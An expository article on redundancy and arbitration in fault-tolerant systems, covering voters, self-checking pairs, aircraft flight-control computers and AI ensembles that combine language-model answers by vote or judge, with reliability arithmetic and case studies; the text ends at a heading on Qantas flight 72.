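# Arbitration between disagreeing AI subsystems and the single points of failure it creates

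## Redundant channels and the component that decides between them

Engineers add redundancy, meaning extra components that do the same job, so that the job still gets done when one component goes wrong. Aircraft carry several flight-control computers for this reason, and some AI developers similarly put one question to several language models and merge the answers. Each redundant component is called a channel. Arbitration is the step that turns the channels' outputs into the single output that moves the rudder or reaches the user, and the component that performs it is the arbiter.

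Suppose three thermometers in one room read 20.1, 20.3 and 35.0 °C, and a heating controller needs one temperature. The two spare thermometers don't help the controller until something picks a number. If the controller is wired only to the third thermometer, and that thermometer is stuck at 35.0 °C, the heating stays off however cold the room gets. Similarly, three language models that give three different dates for one event don't help a user until something picks a date.

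Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction to the field, warns that redundancy alone does not provide fault tolerance. Some mechanism must manage the redundant information and choose from it, and a logical mistake in that mechanism can bring the system down while all the hardware works. This mechanism, the arbiter, can therefore become a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, make this point about single voters (arbiters that apply a fixed rule, such as taking the majority). Adding channels cannot reduce the system's failure probability below the arbiter's own.

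### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates the terms fault, error and failure with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. A defect that ties one input permanently to 0 is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as the correct output is 0. When both inputs should be 1, the gate outputs 0, which is an error. The error remains latent if the 0 changes nothing further on, but if it causes the system to make a wrong decision, the system has failed.

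The chain repeats at every level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. For example, a language model may learn a wrong date in training. The fault lies dormant until someone asks about the event and the model fails by giving the wrong answer. In a system that merges three models, that answer is only a fault in one channel, and the arbiter may still keep it from the user. A wrong output from the arbiter is already the system's output, so no later component can correct it.

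Sources define these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international software vocabulary in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. This nearly reverses the first two links of the chain. Butler follows Avižienis and colleagues in putting the fault first.

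Butler divides the work of fault tolerance into four functions, and the thermometers can illustrate all of them:

- **Masking** keeps a channel's error from reaching the system's output. The arbiter passes on 20.3 and the heating behaves normally.
- **Detection** means noticing that something is wrong, here that one thermometer is far from the other two.
- **Recovery** tries to restore a correct state, for instance by restarting the bad thermometer.
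- **Reconfiguration** removes the faulty channel, usually by ignoring its output from then on.

A system can have one of these without the others. An arbiter may mask a broken thermometer for months without anyone noticing, leaving the room with only two working thermometers.

Reconfiguration matters most when faults occur one after another. Butler describes four computers that vote on whether to release a parachute. Two have failed, so two report "true" and two report "false", and the voting logic could easily pick the wrong value. If the system had dropped the first faulty computer before the second one failed, the two working computers would have outvoted the second faulty one. This only works if the system finds and removes the first fault quickly enough. Butler also advises against letting one component power down another, because a fault in the shutdown circuit could then remove a healthy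 channel.

### Why three channels can do what two cannot

When two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Navigators had the same problem with ships' clocks, and an old saying advised taking one chronometer or three to sea, but never two.

Flad and colleagues describe redundant channels in electronics, where a comparator checks two copies of a circuit against each other and raises a flag when they differ. Something outside the pair then has to act on the flag, perhaps by resetting the circuit. In one encryption circuit they cite, the output holds its previous value until the two copies match again, which stops the wrong value from spreading but doesn't remove the fault.

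Adding a third channel lets the arbiter settle a disagreement by majority vote. In this arrangement, called triple modular redundancy (TMR), three channels do the same work and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them produce. The system is guaranteed to continue without a pause if only one channel is faulty, and the voter needs no information about the task. If two channels fail with the same wrong value, however, they outvote the working one. A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several channels fail on the same demand, can produce this result.

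Flad and colleagues also describe a design that needs no third channel. It keeps two copies of each register, a small store for bits, and adds a parity check, which tests whether the stored bits still fit together. When the check fails on one copy, the circuit uses the other and repairs the bad one. Two copies alone don't show which one is wrong, but a parity check or a third channel can provide that evidence. An AI judge choosing between two answers also depends on such evidence, from its own knowledge or from documents it can consult. Unlike a parity check, which is a fixed calculation, the judge's assessment may itself be mistaken.

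### Exact-match voting and middle-value selection

The simplest voter, an exact-match voter, compares outputs bit by bit. If three computers output 0110, 0110 and 0111, it passes on 0110 and identifies the third computer as faulty. This method requires healthy computers to produce identical outputs, so they must run in step and start from identical inputs. Otherwise, two healthy computers that read a sensor a moment apart can produce different outputs, and the difference will look like a fault.

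Thermometers never meet that condition. Readings of 20.1 and 20.3 can both be sound, but an exact-match voter would find no majority. For such channels, engineers take the middle of the three values, or average some of the middle values when there are more channels. The table compares the middle value with the plain mean for a room at about 20 °C.

| Condition of the thermometers | Readings (°C) | Mean | Middle value |
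|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 20.1, 20.3, 20.4 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| One faulty, far off | 20.1, 20.3, 35.0 | 25.1 | 20.3 |
| One faulty, between the others | 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Two faulty, both high | 20.1, 34.0, 35.0 | 29.7 | 34.0 |

One bad thermometer shifts the mean by almost five degrees, but the middle value stays within the range of the good readings however far off the bad one is. Butler explains why in a footnote, assuming that only one channel is faulty. If the faulty value is the highest or lowest, the middle value comes from a good channel. If the faulty value is the middle one, it lies between two good values, so it is still acceptable. The last row shows what happens when more than one channel is faulty.

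Selecting the middle value masks a fault but does not show whether either of the other two channels is faulty. A thermometer stuck at 20.2 looks healthy until the room temperature changes. To declare a channel faulty, the designer also needs a disagreement threshold, which limits how far a channel may differ from the others.

Butler also lists a mechanical form of voting, in which the channels push on the same part and the working ones overpower the faulty one. The voter is often a program running on the redundant computers themselves rather than a separate device, and designers may have it vote on sensor inputs and intermediate results as well as final outputs.

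### The self-checking pair

Some systems do not use majority voting. In a self-checking pair, two processors receive the same input and a comparator checks their results. If the results match, the comparator releases the output. If they differ, it blocks the output and the pair shuts down. The comparator cannot identify the faulty processor, but it does not need to because both processors are shut down. To avoid losing a working pair to a brief disturbance, the designer can add a counter that makes the shutdown permanent only after several mismatches in a row.

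Airbus builds its flight-control computers on a variant of this principle. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes a computer with a command unit, which moves the control surface, and a monitor unit, which checks the command unit. The two run different software. When their results diverge significantly, relays cut the computer's connections to the outside and a standby computer takes over almost at once. On the A340-600, four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and one is enough. Three would have met the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that an airline could dispatch an aircraft with one computer out of order.

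NASA's Artemis programme uses both approaches. According to NASA's *There's A Traitor Among Us*, the SLS rocket relies on voting and the Orion capsule on self-checking pairs. Orion has four flight control modules with two processors each, according to Logan Kugler's *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026). A module's two processors must agree perfectly before a command goes to the thrusters, and even a single flipped bit takes the module offline, according to HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail*.

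Whether it is enough for a faulty computer to stop sending output depends on what the system does. After a fault, a fail-safe system stops in a safe state, while a fail-operational one keeps working. Traverse and colleagues give an Airbus example of each. On the A310, computers moved the slats, flaps and spoilers. A runaway surface could be catastrophic, but losing the function only meant more work for the crew, so the computers were allowed to stop. On the A320, computers controlled all the surfaces in normal operation, and the system had to be available under all circumstances.

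When a single self-checking pair detects a fault, it can only stop. Two pairs, an arrangement that Butler calls dual-dual, can survive a fault because the second takes over when the first stops transmitting. This requires four processors where TMR needs three, and each fault also removes a healthy processor from service, but the software that manages the redundancy is much simpler. It can accept whichever pair transmits first, or look for a valid output in a fixed order, because a faulty pair should not be transmitting. The system still has an arbiter, but the comparators now do most of its work.

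### Four arbiters in AI systems, and the router

Systems that combine AI models use a vote, a selector, a synthesiser or a monitor. The first three are aggregators, which merge the outputs of several models into one.

A **vote** counts matching answers, as an exact-match voter does, but with a looser definition of a match. "1912" and "It happened in 1912" are different strings, so the developer first has to reduce each answer to a label. That is easy for yes/no questions and numbers, but three paragraphs of medical advice have no majority and no middle value. Voting on labels also discards the reasoning behind each answer, which *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) treats as useful evidence.

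A **selector**, often called a judge, is a model that reads the candidate answers and picks one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge to pick the single best answer and adds, "If all are wrong, pick the closest." The judge must therefore output one of the candidates even when it has correctly found that they are all wrong, which is the opposite of fail-safe. It also writes out the answer instead of giving the candidate's letter, and nothing in the format prevents it from changing the text.

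A **synthesiser** writes a new answer from the candidates. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a system for long research questions, where one model may supply the relevant dates and another the better comparison. Three models answer independently, an intermediate stage records which estimates and qualifications to keep, and a final stage writes the answer. The system saves the intermediate record, so a person can check afterwards what the synthesiser selected. The Model Council feature in Microsoft's Researcher agent is more cautious. It keeps the full reports from GPT and Claude and adds a summary that compares them, so the reader can still read what each model wrote.

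*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system, entered in a biomedical question-answering contest, that replaced majority voting with a judge model. The judge receives the question, the retrieved documents and all the candidate answers, and scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on correctness, faithfulness to the documents and completeness. It then selects the best candidate or, in some configurations, combines several. The developers argue that a judge can penalise invented content that a vote would let through. They found it especially effective on yes/no, factoid and list questions, which are also the questions where a vote is easiest to run.

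A working majority vote must be right when two of three models are right, and this guarantee is what makes TMR attractive. A judge gives up the guarantee, since it may prefer the one wrong answer, perhaps because that answer reads better. But it may also recognise the one good answer when the other two models are wrong in the same way, a case in which a majority vote must be wrong. A synthesiser can even introduce a mistake that none of the models made. How often each of these happens has to be measured.

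A **monitor** tests one answer, rather than merging several, and switches to a backup if that answer fails. Software engineers call this pattern a recovery block. Butler explains that a backup routine produces the output whenever the main routine's result fails an acceptance test. The nearest equivalent among language models is the cascade, which *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a chain of models, ordered mainly by size, that stops at the first suitable response. A cascade saves money because the later models often don't run. This also means that there is often no second answer to compare with the first, and a wrong answer that passes the test goes straight to the user.

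Like these arbiters, a **router** decides which model's answer the user gets, but it decides before any answer exists. Chen and colleagues explain that a router predicts from the query how well each candidate model would do, often weighing cost as well, and sends the query to one of them. A router can be a single point of failure like any arbiter, but it cannot mask a wrong answer because only the chosen model runs.

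## How an unreliable arbiter limits the whole system

A TMR system can fail because too many of its channels are wrong, or because the arbiter turns good outputs into a bad one. Basic probability theory gives the overall chance of failure from both causes, and shows how reliable the arbiter must be for three channels to be better than one.

### Three equal channels and a perfect voter

Suppose each of three channels gives a wrong output with probability p on any one demand, meaning any one request for an output. Suppose also that the channels fail independently, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely, and that the voter never fails. The vote then fails only if at least two channels fail:

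- Exactly two channels fail. There are three possible pairs, each with probability p²(1 − p), which makes 3p²(1 − p).
- All three channels fail, with probability p³.

The sum is the failure probability of the vote:

F = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, a single channel fails on one demand in 100, while the vote fails on about one in 3,400 (F = 0.000298). If the outputs are yes or no, two wrong channels always agree. With more possible answers, they may differ and leave the vote without a majority, which the formula also counts as a failure.

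Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the same formula in terms of reliability, the probability of not failing. They pointed out that redundancy helps most when the parts are already reliable. At p = 0.1 the vote fails on 2.8% of demands, less than a fourfold improvement over one channel. At p = 0.5 the vote is no better than one channel, and above that it is worse.

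Hardware that runs long enough without repair becomes more likely to have failed than to be working. If a channel has a constant failure rate and a mean life of 1,000 hours, the probability that it has failed is about 0.01 after 10 hours and 0.5 after 693 hours. From then on, one channel is more likely to be working than a TMR system built from three of them. The TMR system has a mean life of only 833 hours, even though it is very good at surviving short missions. The university course notes *N-Modular Redundancy* call this a pitfall of relying on a single figure.

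### The failure floor

Now let the voter fail with probability v, and assume that a failed voter always gives a wrong output. The system fails if the voter fails, or if the voter works and the channels have already failed:

Total failure probability = v + (1 − v)F

With p = 0.01 and v = 0.001, the total failure probability is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000298, or about 0.0013. The arbiter causes about 77% of these failures, although it is a tenth as likely to fail as any single channel. This value of v matches the 0.999 reliability that Lyons and Vanderkulk considered reasonable for a voting circuit of their time over one or two hundred hours.

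The formula assumes that the voter fails independently of the channels, but this assumption matters little when both failure probabilities are small. Even if the failures are dependent, the total failure probability cannot exceed v + F, which here is also about 0.0013.

Adding channels reduces F, the probability that a majority fails, but not v, the probability that the arbiter fails. Going from three channels to five lowers F from 0.000298 to about 0.00001, a thirtyfold improvement. The total failure probability only drops from 0.0013 to 0.00101, because it cannot go below the arbiter's own 0.001, the failure floor. John von Neumann described this limit in *Probabilistic Logics*, based on lectures he gave in 1952, for any machine whose output comes from a single final component.

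Flad and colleagues also find that using more than three channels often brings little benefit in practice, partly because the voter becomes more complex. If this complexity makes the voter fail more often, the additional channels raise the lowest failure rate the whole system can achieve.

### How reliable the arbiter has to be

The three channels are only worth having if the whole system fails less often than one channel would. Setting v + (1 − v)F equal to p and solving for v gives the break-even point:

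v = (p − F) / (1 − F)

If each channel fails with probability p = 0.01, the break-even failure probability for the arbiter is about 0.0097. If the arbiter fails more often than that, removing it and two of the three channels would make the system more reliable. The break-even value is always below p, so the arbiter has to be more reliable than a single channel.

| Failure probability of one channel (p) | Vote with a perfect voter (F) | Total with v = 0.001 | Share caused by the arbiter | Break-even v |
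|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.001003 | 99.7% | 0.000997 |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 0.0013 | 77% | 0.0097 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 3.5% | 0.074 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.6% | 0.111 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.3% | 0.074 |

In the first row, the arbiter is as reliable as each channel, and the system is slightly less reliable than a single channel. With poor channels, the same arbiter hardly matters because the channels cause nearly all the failures. Upgrading the channels can therefore turn an arbiter that was good enough into the system's main weakness.

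The break-even value is highest at p = 0.25, where it reaches one ninth. *N-Modular Redundancy* expresses the same limit as a minimum voter reliability of 8/9. Below that, one channel is more reliable than three, however good the channels are. Von Neumann's limit was one sixth because he assumed that a failing component outputs the opposite of what it should. This does a little less damage because it occasionally turns a wrong majority into a right answer.

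According to the course notes, a voter is normally a simple comparator circuit with a reliability close to 1, so it has a negligible effect on the system's total reliability. This doesn't hold for a language model that judges other models' answers. If three models each fail on 1% of demands and the judge causes a failure on 2% of the demands it receives, the system fails about twice as often as one model alone.

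This comparison leaves out the judge's ability to overrule a wrong majority. To include it, let v be the judge's error rate when most channels are right, and r the share of the remaining demands on which it finds the right answer. The total becomes (1 − F)v + F(1 − r). With channels that fail on 1% of demands, F is so small that even a judge that corrected every wrong majority would lower the total by only 0.0003, so a perfect vote would beat it if v were above about 0.03%. The judge can make more mistakes and still beat a perfect vote when the channels are weaker. With channels that fail on 10% of demands, a judge that corrects half of the wrong majorities does so as long as v stays below about 1.4%.

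### When one channel is better than the others

Unlike three copies of a sensor, three different language models may not be about equally reliable. If the channels fail with probabilities a, b and c, a vote with an error-free arbiter fails with probability ab + ac + bc − 2abc, a formula von Neumann also gives. For channels that fail at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4, the result is 0.044, more than four times the failure probability of the best channel alone.

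The vote fails more often than the best channel alone because the two weaker channels wrongly outvote that channel more often than they correct it. The probability that both are wrong while the best channel is right is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.0396, and the probability that both are right while it is wrong is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.0054. The vote therefore adds the difference, about 0.034, to the best channel's failure probability of 0.01. If the two weaker channels are equally good, each must fail on less than about 9% of demands for the vote to beat a best channel that fails on 1%.

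Votes among real language models often have this problem. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three benchmarks. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents. Every trio had an opportunity to do better, since it included a member that was right on some question the best member got wrong. But the other two members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected it.

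Larger votes have shown similar results:

- Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put 3,076 medical questions to twelve models. The majority vote scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The vote cost about ten times as much. Even the best committee that the researchers could pick with hindsight, one of four models, reached only 89.4%.
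- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) covers five-model ensembles chosen with a diversity score. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, and the best member 84.7%. A strict majority vote reached 72.4%, and a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even without a majority, reached 78.1%.

In both cases the vote still beats the average member, so a designer who doesn't know which channel is best may reasonably prefer it. In the example above, picking one of the three channels at random gives a failure probability of 0.17, against 0.044 for the vote. Kim tested a similar situation by choosing the best model on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The vote beat the chosen model in 16%, 13% and 3% of trios, which is somewhat more often than before but still a small minority, so a modest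 amount of testing was usually enough to find a single model that the vote didn't beat.

### Failures that the channels share

The formulas so far assume that the channels fail independently. Kim gives an exact formula that doesn't. If D is the average probability that two given channels fail together, and T is the probability that all three do, a perfect vote fails with probability 3D − 2T. For independent and equal channels, D is p² and T is p³, which gives the TMR formula again. If the channels tend to fail on the same demands, D can be much larger than p².

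Engineers usually describe common cause failures with a single parameter, the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the simplest model, a common cause makes all the redundant channels fail at once, and the remaining failures are independent.

If 10% of the failures of our three channels have a common cause, each channel still fails with probability 0.01, but all three fail together with probability 0.001. With a perfect arbiter, the system's failure probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.0012. Adding the arbiter's own 0.001 brings the total to about 0.0022, and the arbiter's share of it falls from 77% to about 45%. The common cause sets a second lower limit on the system's failure probability, in addition to the arbiter's, and adding channels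 of the same kind lowers neither. Reducing the second limit takes more varied channels rather than a better arbiter. If every failure has a common cause, three channels are no more reliable than one.

A common-cause fraction of 10% is not a pessimistic assumption. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications for valves, detectors and other safety equipment at six oil and gas installations. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% previously assumed in the industry's data handbook. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives at most 10% for sensors and valves, and at most 5% for the controllers that process their signals.

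The fraction is also hard to estimate. For one type of sensor, Hauge and colleagues had records of 54 failures, 13 of which belonged to three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two sensors. Three accepted ways of estimating the fraction from these records gave 24%, 13% and 18%. The difficulty is partly that a common cause disables the whole group in the simple model, but real ones often disable only some of it.

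### A vote among three language models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied this arithmetic to an AI pipeline that looks up a chemical and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. Each statement has a code, such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid. One agent finds the agency's page, a second turns it into images, and a third reads the codes from the images. The researchers replaced the third agent with three models and a voter, and gave all three models the same saved pages.

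The voter considers each code separately and keeps it if a majority of the models output it. If one model misses one code and another misses a different one, the vote still returns both. It loses a code only when two models miss the same one. An answer counted as correct only if its codes exactly matched the agency's record.

The test used nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Each model received each substance ten times, which made 270 calls, and three calls to Gemini were lost to server errors. Two of the substances have a single hazard statement and seven have several. The researchers assumed that 80% of the demands in real use would involve substances with several statements.

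| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability | Probability of ten demands without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.036 | 0.69–0.995 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082–0.126 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339–0.377 | 0.009–0.016 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 0.036–0.062 | 0.53–0.70 |
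| Vote, from its observed results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012–0.050 | 0.60–0.89 |

The estimates build on a method for single models from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). That method defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. The ranges show how much each estimate depends on the analyst's starting assumptions. They do not include uncertainty from a small sample, so they are not confidence intervals.

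On substances with several statements, the three models failed at rates of 0, 0.10 and 0.43, close to the example of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4. As in the example, the vote was much better than the weakest model and better than the middle one, but not clearly better than the best, GPT-5-mini. The vote's calculated range is worse than GPT-5-mini's and barely touches it. The vote's observed results were better than calculated and overlap with GPT-5-mini's range. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they should have failed together on about three runs, but they never did. This may well be luck, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others.

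Tunctürk and colleagues then varied the voter's failure probability (v in the earlier formulas) and varied the common-cause fraction between 0 and 1.

| Voter failure probability | Vote fails, no common cause | Vote fails, common-cause fraction of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0347–0.0611 | 0.0349–0.0714 |
| 0.001 | 0.0357–0.0620 | 0.0359–0.0723 |
| 0.01 | 0.0443–0.0705 | 0.0446–0.0807 |
| 0.05 | 0.0830–0.1080 | 0.0832–0.1178 |
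| 0.10 | 0.1312–0.1550 | 0.1314–0.1642 |

A voter that fails on 0.1% of demands makes little difference. If it fails on 5%, the lower end of the range for the whole system's failure rate reaches 0.082, the rate for Gemini alone, and the vote loses most of its advantage over the middle model. At 10%, the vote is worse than Gemini. These voter failure rates are all assumptions, including the 0.1% used for the calculated row in the first table, because the study did not measure how often its voter failed.

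The common-cause fraction appears to matter much less because the researchers applied it only to the failures of the strongest model. That model hardly ever failed, so even a fraction of 1 adds little. The parameter doesn't cover causes shared only by the two weaker models, which would let them outvote the strongest one more often.

The small sample limits all of these comparisons. Asking the same model about the same substance ten times doesn't give ten independent results. The researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267, and they had not selected the nine substances at random. Counting each substance once instead of counting every run widened the range for the vote to 0.048–0.407 and the range for GPT-5-mini to 0.004–0.335. These ranges overlap so much that the data cannot show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable. The models may also have seen the hazard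 classifications in training, in which case part of the test measured memory rather than reading.

The vote masked 36 of the individual models' 37 failures, and the one it did not mask is perhaps the most useful result. It occurred in a run on acetone in which the call to Gemini was lost. With one model missing, the voter required the two remaining models to agree on each code. Qwen had left out a code that GPT-5-mini reported, so the voter dropped it. If all three models had been available, a single omission could not have removed the code.

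The voting program followed its rule, but the rule had changed from two out of three to two out of two. Gemini's calls were lost on three runs, and two of those involved substances with one hazard statement, on which no model ever failed. The fallback therefore had only one real test, and it failed. If this counts as an arbiter failure, the rate was one in 90 demands, or about 1%, which is ten times what the researchers had assumed, though a single event can't establish a rate. Their calculation also left out the fallback. They recommend testing the combining rule like any other component, including what it does when a channel is missing. A fallback that kept every code reported by either model would have returned the right answer here, but it would also have passed on any code that one of them had invented.

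## Deciding when channels disagree, and failures of that decision

The vote on acetone failed because of a rule that applied only when a channel was missing. Arbiters in aircraft contain many such rules, which engineers call redundancy management. The rules set how far apart two readings must be to count as a disagreement, how long the disagreement must last, what value to use in the meantime, and whether to exclude a channel and for how long. They may also settle ties. On the three aircraft described below, these rules caused failures while the computers ran as programmed.

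### How large a difference counts, and for how long

Healthy sensors on an aircraft rarely give identical readings, partly because they are noisy and sit in different places. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986), a NASA review of four flight-control systems, describes a "tolerance window" made up of a disagreement threshold and a persistence limit, which is how long a signal may stay beyond the threshold before the system declares it failed.

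Timing alone can produce a large difference between readings. If a control surface is moving at 30 degrees per second and one computer reads its position 20 milliseconds after another, the two readings differ by 0.6 degrees although both are right. The threshold has to be above this, with some allowance for noise, or the arbiter will exclude healthy channels whenever the aircraft manoeuvres. But the arbiter will then miss a fault that shifts a reading by less than the threshold.

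Synchronised computers, which work through their programs in step, can use tighter windows. Regenie and colleagues also found them easier to test, and most digital flight-control systems of the time were synchronised. But each computer depends on signals from the others, and synchronising them requires extra hardware and software. Unsynchronised computers are more independent, but the time gap between their readings keeps changing, so their windows must be wider.

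Requiring a disagreement to persist before excluding a channel allows a tighter threshold. Suppose noise pushes a healthy channel over the threshold on 1% of comparisons, and the arbiter makes 64 comparisons a second. If one bad comparison were enough, the arbiter would typically exclude the channel within two seconds. If it took four in a row, and each comparison were independent of the last, it would do so about once in 440 hours.

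Successive comparisons are not independent during a manoeuvre. A sudden turn can keep two healthy readings apart for many comparisons in a row, so requiring a disagreement to persist protects healthy channels least when the aircraft is moving fastest. This requirement also gives a real fault some time to act before the arbiter removes the faulty channel.

A threshold that is too wide can be as dangerous as one that is too tight. Rushby's *What FM can offer DFCS Design*, a slide deck on applying mathematical verification to flight control, gives an example from the X-29, an experimental aircraft. The X-29 had one air-data probe on the nose and two on the sides, and the aircraft used the nose reading if it was within the threshold of both side readings. The designers set a wide threshold because the probes' positions caused errors in some flight conditions. If the nose probe had failed at low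 speed and read zero, its reading would still have been within the threshold, and the aircraft would have become unstable. Engineers discovered this in simulation, after 162 flights had been at risk.

### What to do with a suspect channel

While the persistence time runs, the arbiter still has to output a value. With three channels, it can pass on the middle value. It can also hold the last value from before the disagreement, which works for a brief glitch, but the held value goes out of date.

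The rule for combining channels usually changes as channels drop out. Regenie and colleagues describe how this worked on NASA's F-8, an early aircraft with digital flight control. Its computers took the middle value of three good sensors, or the average of two after one had failed. After a second failure, they used a fixed default value and switched off the functions that needed those sensors.

A system that permanently excludes a channel after a false alarm loses a healthy channel, but one that readmits excluded channels risks letting an intermittent fault return. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s final report on the Qantas accident described below, shows that the Airbus A330 has used both approaches. If a reading from one of the A330's three air data units differed from the middle value for too long, the flight-control computers ignored the affected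 part of that unit for the rest of the flight, without warning the crew. When a flight-control computer shut down, the crew could sometimes restart it.

Ties are a problem for any even number of channels. If four thermometers read 20.1, 20.3, 35.0 and 35.2 °C, averaging the two middle values gives 27.65 °C, which is far from all four readings. For a yes/no decision, the designer can choose the tie-breaking answer in advance if one kind of mistake is clearly less harmful. For example, a system that shuts down a chemical plant can treat a two-against-two split as a reason to shut down. A preset answer doesn't help with Butler's parachute, where releasing it too early and failing to release it may both be fatal.

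Otherwise, the arbiter needs evidence beyond the votes. The most detailed example comes from the AFTI/F-16, a fighter that NASA and the US military modified to test digital flight control. Mackall (1988) explains in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* that earlier aircraft needed four channels to keep working fully after any two failures. The AFTI designers wanted to do this with three to save money, so the arbiter had to choose correctly between the last two channels when they disagreed. The specification required a 95% chance of full operation after a second failure of the same kind of device.

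The arbiter could draw on several sources of evidence:

- **Known faults elsewhere.** Suppose the pitch-rate sensor in channel A had already failed, and then an electrical inverter failed in channel B. If the sensors in B and C now disagreed, the software attributed this to the inverter and used the sensor in C.
- **A model.** For the actuators, which move the control surfaces, the computers ran a software model and compared the real behaviour with it.
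- **A self-test.** When two computers disagreed, they could test themselves.

If none of this settled a disagreement between two sensors, the control software switched to a version that didn't need them. The same kinds of evidence could break a two-against-two tie. A system can also avoid some ties by removing the first faulty channel before another fails, as Butler recommends. If there is time, it can pass the decision to a person.

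### AFTI/F-16: healthy computers that declared each other failed

The AFTI/F-16 had three digital flight-control computers and an analogue backup. The manufacturer, General Dynamics, left the computers unsynchronised. According to Rushby, it believed synchronisation would introduce a single point of failure, through which lightning or electromagnetic interference could disable the system. Leaving them unsynchronised made the computers more independent but the thresholds much harder to set.

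Mackall describes how the designers set these thresholds. Each computer calculated a command for every control surface, and a command counted as failed if it differed from the others by more than 15% of its full range for four cycles, or about 62 milliseconds. Healthy computers differed by more than this during fast manoeuvres, so the designers added the surface's rate of movement to the threshold. For example, a surface that had moved by 5% of its range in the previous cycle had a threshold of 20%.

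Even the original 15% threshold allowed an error of 3.75 degrees on the horizontal tail. At low altitude and high speed, a fault of that size could jolt the aircraft with more than 3 g, well beyond the specification. The threshold was therefore too loose to meet the safety requirement, even though it was already too tight for manoeuvres.

Another problem was that the actuators treated even small differences between the three commands as faults. To avoid this, all three computers sent channel B's command as long as nothing had failed. Mackall writes that, within the failure thresholds, the triple system "appeared as a single system with one channel controlling the aircraft."

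On flight 44, sensor noise and timing differences led each computer to declare the other two failed. The analogue backup did not take over, because the designers had planned for two channels failing one after the other but not simultaneously. The aircraft flew home on a single digital channel, although no hardware had failed.

On Flight 36, the wide threshold caused the opposite problem by letting a wrong reading through. A fault in the control software had thrown the aircraft out of controlled flight for three seconds, during which it rolled through 360 degrees and exceeded the design load of its vertical tail. At the steep angle it reached, one of the small wings near the nose blocked the airflow to a side probe. After the probe's wrong reading got through, the channels took different paths through the control software. Rushby reports that, in several parts of the aircraft's flight range,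 the same error would have made the whole digital system fail and revert to the analogue backup.

Thresholds are especially hard to set when healthy computers can take different paths through a program. Suppose the program uses one formula when the aircraft rolls at less than 10 degrees per second and another above that. Two healthy computers that read 9.9 and 10.1 will use different formulas, and their outputs may be far apart. A threshold wide enough to accept both outputs could be too wide to catch real faults.

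A software switch of this kind in the roll control repeatedly made the AFTI/F-16 report a failed channel in flight. The engineers changed the software so that the three computers would vote on the switch's position and all take the same path. They tested the change extensively, including in simulation, but the problem occurred again on the next flight. The software calculated the voted value correctly, but each computer then went on using its own unvoted value. A test that checked only the result of the vote would have missed this mistake.

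Rushby also cites Mackall's overall conclusion that nearly all the failure indications came from design oversights about unsynchronised operation rather than from hardware. According to Mackall's own paper, the engineers also had no simulation of the redundancy management for studying how it interacted with the control software.

### Qantas flight 72: a gap in the rule for spikes

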